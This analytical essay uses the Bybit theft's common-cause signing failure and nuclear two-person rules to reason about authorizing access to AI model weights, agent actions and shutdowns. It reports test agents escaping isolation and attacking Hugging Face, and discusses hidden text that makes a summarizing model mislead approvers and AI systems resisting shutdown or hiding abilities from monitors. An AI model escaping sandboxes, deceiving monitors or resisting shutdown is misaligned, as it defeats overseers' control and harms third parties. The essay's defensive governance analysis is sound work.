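Bybit (2025) said the theft happened on February 21, during a scheduled transfer from the cold wallet to the hot wallet. The signing page displayed the correct address, according to the company's first public post, quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025). But the signers' devices signed a different instruction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the attackers controlled. The chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and thought he was authorizing a routine amount, Minh Ngoc and Hoang Quan (2025) reported. The attackers submitted the signed instruction themselves and took more than 400,000 units of ether and a related token.

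The attackers took over the laptop of a developer at Safe and used hijacked login sessions to get past multi-factor authentication, according to Safe's findings in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). They then altered the website so that it worked normally for everyone except Bybit. They did not need to steal any signer's key or break the cryptography. From the altered code, Rivas and colleagues infer that each later signer also saw the genuine transfer on the website.

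The signers could also have noticed the switch on the hardware devices that held their keys. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* cites an expert who says they approved without verifying the full details there. Checking would have been hard because, as Rivas and colleagues explain, some devices can't display such an instruction in readable form, and on others the real and false versions look much alike. One field showed that this was not an ordinary transfer, but Bybit had legitimately approved an instruction with the same setting in January.

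### Who was responsible

Within a week of the theft, the FBI (2025) attributed it to North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* and called the activity "TraderTraitor". The security firm Sygnia found that the attack had not come through Bybit's infrastructure, according to CTech's *Israeli cyber firm Sygnia cracks Bybit hack, revealing flaw behind $1.5B theft*. A second firm, Verichains, independently reached the same conclusions, DL News reported.

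*Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in Bybit's procedures that let the deception succeed: too little independent verification before approval, and no real-time monitoring for unusual signing patterns. Rivas and colleagues also criticize Bybit's choice of a wallet that could do far more than the exchange needed. A wallet that could only send currency would have shown the signers a readable message and had no built-in way to replace its own program.

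### One cause for every key holder

*The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), which the security firm Trail of Bits published on the day of the theft, suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. The later finding that they had compromised one developer's laptop is more troubling for multi-party authorization, because that laptop was enough to deceive every signer. If attackers have a 2 percent chance of taking over any given machine, their chance of independently taking over three signers' machines is one in 125,000, compared with one in 50 for the developer's laptop.

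The k-of-n formula leaves out such common-cause failures. To include them, let c be the probability that one deception defeats every key holder, and let R be the probability of wrongful approval that the formula gives for independent holders. Then:

P(wrongful approval) = c + (1 − c) × R

Suppose that each holder independently goes wrong with probability 0.02, as before, and that c is 0.005. Moving from a 2-of-3 rule to 3-of-5 cuts R about fifteenfold, from 0.00118 to 0.00008. But the total risk falls by only 18 percent, from about 0.0062 to 0.0051, and adding more holders cannot bring it below 0.005.

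| Rule | No common cause | c = 0.0005 | c = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.00118 | 0.00168 | 0.00618 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.00008 | 0.00058 | 0.00508 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.000005 | 0.00051 | 0.00501 |

With these numbers, an organization with a 2-of-3 rule gains much more by cutting c to a tenth than by adding four key holders. Once c is that low, moving to 3-of-5 cuts the total risk by about two-thirds, so a third approval becomes worthwhile again.

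It is hard to measure c. A long record of correct transfers is weak evidence, since a shared display can work perfectly until someone tampers with it. Tests that plant a bad request also miss the problem if the display describes the request accurately. To estimate c, testers would have to falsify the display and see whether anyone noticed.

### Separate screens, devices and software

Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends a second check on a separate, secure computer. Different software on that computer would compute the hash, or fingerprint, of the intended transaction, and the signer would compare it byte by byte with the hash shown on the hardware device. This works if signers do it every time, but comparing long strings of characters is the kind of task tired people skip.

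One careful signer may not be enough, because under a k-of-n rule attackers need to deceive only k holders. No more than k − 1 holders should therefore rely on the same display. A 3-of-5 rule needs at least three independent displays, with two holders on each of two and one on the third. If four holders used the same website, attackers who controlled it could get three approvals without deceiving the fifth holder.

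Which organizations hold the keys may also matter less than the tools they use. WazirX, an Indian exchange, lost about $230 million in July 2024 from a wallet that required four signatures, one of them from an outside custody company. Separate machines can share a weakness too. In November 2026 attackers took $12.6 million from Chainflip, a cryptocurrency network whose operators hold shares of its keys on their own computers. The network says, according to Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, that a flaw in an outside company's networking software let the attackers extract key shares from several operators' machines. An accurate display would not have helped, because the attackers signed without anyone's approval.

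People who approve an action need to see what it will do. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) finds that current wallets offer few warnings and do not explain transactions in a way people can easily understand. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes having machines do much of the checking. Before signing, several independent systems would each work out what the exact data to be signed would do and compare that with what the user had authorized. Each authorization would work only once and count against a budget. A change to the wallet's own program would need a separate approval process.

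European payment rules already contain a simpler version of this idea. The code that authorizes an electronic payment must be specific to the amount and the recipient, and it becomes invalid if either changes.

### Delays and limits on amount

A delay between approval and execution gives someone else time to notice a deception, as the one-vote timer for missiles does. Bybit's transfer was scheduled, so it could probably have waited a day. In that time, a separate service could have compared the signed instruction with the intended transfer. Rivas and colleagues suggest a similar service, which would check transactions against the company's policies, and note that the signatures sent to Safe could be monitored.

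If such a service caught nine out of ten deceptions in time, c would fall from 0.005 to 0.0005. The wallet's program would have to enforce the delay, because the attackers bypassed the website when they submitted the instruction.

A rule requiring extra approval for large payments would not have applied to the instruction that the Bybit signers approved, because it transferred no currency. The instruction gave the attackers the power to make every later payment, so a useful limit has to treat a change of control like a transfer of the entire balance.

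A cap on withdrawals could also have slowed the theft. With a cap of 40,000 ether a day, for example, the attackers would have needed about ten days to empty the wallet. But the cap would have had to sit outside the program they replaced, just as RAND's limit on outbound data works best in hardware that an intruder cannot reconfigure.

### What changed, and the thefts that followed

Safe soon fixed one weakness. Rivas and colleagues confirmed that its server now rejects a proposed transaction if its signature belongs to a different transaction. This blocks part of the method used against Bybit, but attackers who controlled the website could still change what it displayed.

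According to Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security*, the company's changes included encrypting all communications and consolidating its hardware security modules, which are devices that protect keys. These measures make keys and messages harder to steal, but they would not have warned signers who were using their own keys to approve a false request.

In a similar theft on April 1, 2026, attackers tricked administrators of Drift, a trading platform, into approving fraudulent transactions and stole about $295 million (Stone, 2026, *Drift Hacker Moves $61M in Ether Through Tornado Cash*). Drift runs on the Solana blockchain, whose developers have since proposed removing a feature that lets people sign a transaction offline and submit it much later. Brooks (2026), in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*, writes that the feature would end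 in 2027 and that exchanges would have to rethink how long an approval stays valid. An approval that never expires lets an attacker choose when to use it. An organization can set an expiry and still leave time to catch mistakes if an approved action may run only between, say, 24 and 48 hours after approval, and any key holder can cancel it before then.

In the biggest theft since then, software rather than people approved the transfers. On October 29, 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest exchange, most of it within about 20 minutes. The company's early findings pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop and showed no sign of a stolen key (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*). The FBI again blamed North Korea (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). Exchanges let software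 approve payments from hot wallets because customers want their money quickly (Donnelly, 2026, *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*), and Binance's software signed whatever the attackers submitted. Bitget, another exchange, had lost $387 million in the same way a month earlier.

The Binance theft did test limits and delays, and any limits the company had were not enough. As at Bybit, one of the signed instructions handed over control of a wallet instead of making a payment. Less than four minutes later, a single transaction took about $2.5 billion from it. A one-day delay on changes of control would have given Binance a chance to cancel that instruction without slowing ordinary withdrawals.

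Binance froze around $3 billion because the issuers of some digital currencies can block stolen funds, but nobody can freeze a stolen copy of a model's weights.

### One dashboard or one summary

Suppose two custodians at an AI developer approve requests on the same internal dashboard. An attacker who controls the dashboard could show both of them a request to copy a small test model while asking the storage system for the company's best one. Even honest, careful and well-vetted custodians could approve it. Replacing one of them with an outside auditor would not help if the auditor used the same dashboard.

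The lessons from Bybit apply well here. The storage system could identify the file it was about to release, its size and its destination, then send those facts directly to each custodian's own device. The custodians would sign those facts, and the system would release only what they had signed for. Running different software on the two devices would make this safer still.

An AI model's summary can mislead approvers in the same way. If an agent requests approval to run a long program, its approvers may read another model's summary instead of the code. Text hidden in the code might cause that model to describe the program as harmless, and every approver would then read the same false summary. Giving two approvers summaries from different models would help, though perhaps not much, because models trained on similar text may well share weaknesses. Having one approver read the code itself would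 be better.

The comparison with Bybit does not hold when nobody can say exactly what an action will do. Software can work out who will receive money from a transfer, how much they will receive, and whether control of the wallet will change. The effects of copying a file are nearly as easy to check. But an approver cannot learn everything a program will do from an accurate display of its code, and no method can predict this for every program. A trial run in an isolated copy of the system may reveal some effects, although the program could behave differently later. An email's wording is easy to display, but its effect depends on the reader.

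For actions like these, separate displays remove only the part of c that comes from tampering. If 0.004 of the 0.005 came from a mistake that every approver would make even with accurate information, perfect displays would reduce the risk under a 3-of-5 rule only from 0.0051 to 0.0041. Limits can do more in such cases, because a cap on the money an agent may spend or the machines it may change works even if every approver has misunderstood the request.

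## Where the comparison with nuclear weapons holds and where it fails

Proposals for multi-party authorization in AI borrow from nuclear practice, but few of the decisions they cover closely resemble a missile launch. The table compares a launch decision with three kinds of AI approval.

| | Nuclear launch | Access to model weights | Large training run | AI agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the keys guard | A missile or warhead | A file | Chips, or permission to use them | A command, message or payment |
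| How often a request comes | No order to use a weapon since 1945 | Undisclosed, probably seldom | Perhaps a few hundred over several years | Up to thousands a day in one company |
| How long a decision may take | Minutes | Hours or days | Weeks | Seconds or minutes |
| Can the key holder tell what they are authorizing? | They can tell whether the order is genuine | Mostly, if the display is honest | Only from forecasts and tests | Often only in part |
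| Can anyone copy the object? | No | Yes, exactly | Others can repeat the run | Many agents can repeat the action |
| Whom the rule binds | Crews and handlers, not the president | Employees, and perhaps executives | Developers, including their leaders, under most proposals | The user or the user's employer |

### The closest match

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds best for access to model weights. Few employees need to copy a frontier model, so it is practical to have a second person examine every request. The harm from a theft may be grave, and the developer cannot undo it. AI developers and nuclear forces also both have to worry about people they trust, since a colleague may be the only person able to stop an engineer or officer who has legitimate access.

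An early nuclear arrangement resembles the proposals for outside key holders. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian agency made the bombs, and only the president could authorize their transfer to the military. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, points out that President Harry Truman at first controlled the weapons by not giving them to the armed forces. Dropping a bomb therefore required both the civilians who held it and the military crews trained to drop it.

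This separation would be harder for an AI developer, because a model has to be on working servers to be useful, while a bomb can stay in storage for years. A separate organization could still keep the weights of models that a developer had finished training but not yet released, or had decided never to release.

### More time for some decisions, less for others

American planners designed the launch system to work in minutes because they feared a surprise Soviet attack that would cripple their ability to respond. Copying a model's weights can wait a day, and an 11-week training run can start a week late. Key holders for weights and training runs therefore have much more time than a missile crew, and can interview the person who made the request, order more tests or consult an outside expert.

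AI agents leave people far less time to judge each action. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, notes that the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions in a weekend, or about six a minute over 48 hours. No pair of people could have judged each one properly, and a large company's agents may take many more.

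Nuclear planners wrote strike plans in peacetime because there would be little time to plan once a launch decision was needed. The launch message therefore only has to identify the plan the president has chosen. Approving an AI agent's plan or budget in advance saves time in the same way. But advance approval leaves more undecided for an agent, because a strike plan names its targets, while an agent's plan usually leaves the agent to work out many of the steps.

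### A genuine order and a wise one

Launch officers compare codes to check that an order is genuine, not to judge whether it is wise. Wellerstein explains that under American doctrine, using nuclear weapons is a political decision that neither the armed forces nor an individual soldier has the authority to make.

Comparing codes is much easier than judging an action. A forger guessing a random six-letter code would succeed about once in 309 million attempts, and an officer can easily see when two codes differ. In Yan's experiment with AI assistants, by contrast, the people who reviewed every action approved 40 percent of the ones that overreached. The nuclear record is evidence that pairs of trained people can check whether an order is authentic, but not that they could tell a safe training run from a dangerous one.

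Developers can reduce some AI approvals to checking that an order is authentic. A committee might decide that a model should go to a new data center and sign an order naming the file, the destination and the number of copies. The custodians making the copies would then only have to confirm that the order was genuine and that their equipment was about to do what the order described. This leaves the hard judgment to people with time to make it. It also means that a second opinion matters most in the committee, whereas in the nuclear system one person makes the corresponding decision.

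The nuclear system has an informal check on unwise orders, because people can refuse to carry them out. When critics ask what would happen if a mad president ordered an attack, the usual answer is that somebody would defy an obviously insane command. Wellerstein thinks this is the wrong case to plan for. A bad order might come in a real crisis, from a president with poor judgment and belligerent advisers, and many people might think it a mistake but feel obliged to obey. After a Senate hearing on the subject in 2017, he concluded that the military saw refusal narrowly, as a question about the laws of war, and had no formal procedure for dealing with a president who insisted.

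An AI developer that wants its key holders to exercise judgment cannot model their role on that of a nuclear launch crew. It has to tell them the reasons for each request and give them a recognized procedure for refusing, so that a refusal does not look like disobedience.

### One warhead and many copies

An inspector can count warheads and notice that one is missing, and a government that recovers a stolen warhead removes the danger. Counting and recovery don't help much with stolen model weights, because a thief takes a copy, which leaves the original in place, and can make more copies.

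Each additional copy of the weights also gives thieves another chance to steal the model. Suppose a developer keeps a model at ten data centers, each with an independent 1 percent chance per year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent a year. A country with ten warheads at ten equally secure sites would face the same odds of a theft, but the thief would probably get only one warhead. Someone who steals one copy of the weights can run as many copies as they have chips for. Halving the number of sites would reduce the developer's risk to 4.9 percent, even if approvers were no more careful.

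Storing a model as a file also lets the developer restart it after shutting it down by mistake, whereas nobody can recall a Minuteman missile after launch.

### The person above the two-person rule

The two-person rule restrains the people who handle and launch American nuclear weapons, but not the president, who alone can order their use and needs nobody's agreement. Knight-Boyle dates the formal policy of "sole authority" to 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024. Wellerstein reports that William Perry, a former secretary of defense, confirmed that the secretary's role is mainly advisory and that a determined president could bypass it. Some analysts used to believe that the secretary could block an order by declining to pass it on.

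Presidential control began as a restraint on the military. According to Knight-Boyle, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the directive to bomb Hiroshima, which a general sent on July 25, 1945. Truman knew that a bombing was coming and could have prevented it, but he did not start the process that produced the directive. The directive also told the bomber force to drop additional bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Wellerstein says it is unclear whether Truman expected a second attack so soon. On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be used without his explicit authority.

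Two senior officials approved that directive, but they approved an open-ended series of attacks, so nobody had to decide again before the second one. A permission that lets an AI agent repeat an action indefinitely has the same flaw, no matter how many people sign it.

Since 1945, any use of nuclear weapons has required the president's approval, unless a president delegates the power, and that approval has also been enough on its own. A reform could require one other person to agree while keeping the president's approval necessary, so that no general could start a nuclear war.

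Relying on one person makes the system fragile as well as dangerous. After a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan in 1981, the card with his nuclear codes went into the hospital trash along with his clothes, and the FBI later recovered it. President Bill Clinton's codes were reportedly missing for months.

Wellerstein takes two arguments for sole authority seriously. One is speed, since a warning of incoming missiles may leave only minutes to respond. The other is that an enemy might fear retaliation less if it expected a group to hesitate, or if it could disable the system by killing one person whose approval was required. Letting any two of three people approve a launch would reduce the danger from a single killing, but not the delay. Perry and the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argue that the United States should be confident of surviving a first strike and retaliating afterwards, which would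 relieve the time pressure. Both arguments for sole authority are much weaker when the president wants to strike first, because there is usually time to consult a second person before starting a war.

Many people would prefer to require a second person's approval. A poll that Knight-Boyle cites found that 61 percent of Americans were somewhat or very uncomfortable with sole authority. In July 2025, Nobel laureates meeting in Chicago called for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. As the second person, a cabinet member whom the president could dismiss would be a weaker check than a leader of Congress, but would probably be easier to reach in an emergency.

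### Keys that bind a company's leaders

Exempting an AI company's leaders from multi-party authorization is harder to justify than exempting a president from it for nuclear launches. A chief executive faces no threat like an incoming missile that would require copying a model within minutes, and being able to do so does not deter anyone.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that leaders may be the people who most need restraining. In the past, someone who wanted to seize a country needed help from soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems loyal to one leader could replace them. The head of an AI company could also build secret loyalties into systems that the government later relies on, or reserve the most powerful AI capabilities for a small group. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models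 for secret loyalties and share access to their most capable systems among several parties. The last check on a president who orders a missile launch is that the crew can refuse, and an AI system that always obeyed its owner would remove the equivalent check.

A second approver who reports to the chief executive does little to restrain the chief executive. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, an internal group recommends safeguards for dangerous models. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. The leaders therefore have the final say unless the committee can overrule them.

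The committee gained a stronger position in October 2025, when OpenAI finished restructuring as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change with conditions. The committee is part of the nonprofit that oversees the company, and can require safety measures, including halting a model's release.

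Critics dispute how much power this approval right gives the committee. Not For Private Gain quotes court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said that it had formally requested two delays, that its questions had held up other models, and that nobody had resisted. The campaign found this encouraging, but complained that OpenAI had not disclosed what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval. The committee's members serve part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff for overseeing the company.

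Independence is another problem, because in September 2026 everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. When the same director approves a plan on one board and reviews it on the other, the second approval doesn't add an independent judgment. OpenAI had agreed that within a year of the restructuring it would name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, but it had not yet done so.

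A veto over releases would also come too late to prevent some dangers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal tests, and OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew about their earlier escapes.

OpenAI has since proposed checks on training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team must look for flaws in the safety argument and write a dissenting report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice.

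The dissenting report addresses common-cause failure well, because it gives the reviewers a source of information other than the team that wants to proceed. The vetoes restrain the company's leadership less than they appear to, because all the reviewers are part of that leadership. Auditors and the board's committee would have access to the safety documents, but the guidelines as reported give only the senior leaders a veto.

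### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work otherwise, which nuclear specialists call the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because an extra lock or approver makes unauthorized use less likely but also creates another way for a valid order to fail. The Air Force favored "always" when it let Titan II crews keep the code for the missile's fuel valve in the same safe as the launch keys.

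Developers protecting model weights can favour "never" over "always" much more strongly than nuclear planners can. If a valid request to copy a model fails because a custodian is ill, a project loses a day. A failed launch order could leave a country unable to respond to an attack, and an enemy who expected such failures might be more willing to attack. A developer can therefore accept a 2-of-2 rule that delays one request in five, but a commander planning for retaliation probably could not.

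Stopping an AI system has its own always/never problem. A shutdown must work when the system is dangerous, but hospitals, banks and power companies may depend on the same model, so nobody should be able to turn it off on a whim.

### Several keys to start, one to stop

Requiring more people to approve an action makes it less likely to happen. That improves safety when the action is dangerous, but reduces it when the action is a shutdown.

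Suppose five people can order a shutdown. In a real emergency, each has an independent 80 percent chance of being reachable, understanding the danger and ordering a shutdown in time. Each also has a 1 percent chance of wrongly ordering a shutdown in an ordinary month.

| Orders needed to stop | Chance of stopping in a real emergency | Chance of a wrongful stop in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 4.9% |
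| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 0.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 94.2% | 0.001% |
| 5 of 5 | 32.8% | Almost zero |

Unanimity, the strictest rule for starting a training run, would let the system keep running in two emergencies out of three.

OpenAI's rules favor stopping. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that looks for activity such as data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It does not say whether all three teams must agree that an alarm is false.

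Flagged work should stop unless somebody clears it, which reverses the default of the one-vote timer for missiles. The September guidelines go further by making the pause automatic if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. But acknowledging an alert takes less thought than clearing it, so a tired employee could prevent the automatic pause without investigating.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts the model's output within 35 seconds of somebody deciding to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails, so an attacker cannot keep a model running just by crashing the system. But this means an ordinary fault could interrupt all the connected research. That is tolerable in a laboratory, but would be much less so if a hospital were using the model to monitor patients.

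OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing a concern, and the teams then have up to 30 minutes to clear it. At the average pace of the attack on Hugging Face, agents could take about 350 actions in that hour and three more in the 35 seconds the switch takes to stop them. A faster switch would barely help, but pausing the agents before investigating could prevent about half of those actions.

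An off switch only helps if someone decides to use it. On June 27, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to the test that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later. It was not running its monitors of the models' reasoning on those tests, so even a rule that paused work after every uncleared alert might not have applied. If more people had had both the evidence and the power to stop the tests, someone would have been more likely to act.

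### One official with a kill switch

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. Congress in July, would give the government the power to stop AI systems. Large AI companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from producing output and shut it down. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

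The secretary of homeland security could order a company to use these controls after determining that a serious incident had occurred. Ten deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behavior would qualify. So would an AI system that resisted a shutdown or hid its abilities from a monitor, so the government would not have to wait for a disaster. The secretary would have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, but could issue the order without their agreement.

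A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The order would not expire by itself, and a company that ignored it could be fined up to $20 million a day. That is a severe penalty for a company near the bill's revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its models. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from its models would lose more each day by shutting them all down than by paying the fine, though the government could also ask a court to enforce the order.

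The features that make a shutdown fast also make it easy to abuse. An official might exaggerate an incident to punish a company that had criticized the government, or to help a competitor. Even an honest official could misread the evidence and cut off services that people rely on. The bill requires orders to be proportionate and requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it leaves both judgments to the secretary.

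A quorum would make such mistakes less likely. In the table above, requiring two orders instead of one cuts wrongful stops from 4.9 percent to 0.1 percent a month and lowers reliability in an emergency by less than one percentage point. The loss could be larger in practice. Just as an enemy in a nuclear war could kill a necessary approver, an attacker, or an AI system trying to avoid shutdown, could block a 2-of-2 quorum by cutting off one official's communications. Waiting for the second person also takes time. If five people each take an average of 30 minutes to respond, with exponentially distributed times, the first responds after six minutes on average and the second 7.5 minutes later. Agents working at the pace of the Hugging Face attack would take about 45 more actions in those 7.5 minutes.

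The law could avoid most of that delay by letting one official order a stop immediately and requiring a quorum to extend it. The order might lapse after three days unless an independent panel confirmed it. Having the secretary of commerce and the intelligence director confirm it would add less protection than two independent confirmations, because both serve the same president as the official who gave the order.

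The model should not restart automatically when an order lapses. Restarting is a new decision to run a system that somebody considered dangerous, so the developer's own reviewers should have to approve it. A second order about the same incident should need the panel's agreement before it takes effect, so that one official cannot extend a shutdown by reissuing the order every three days.
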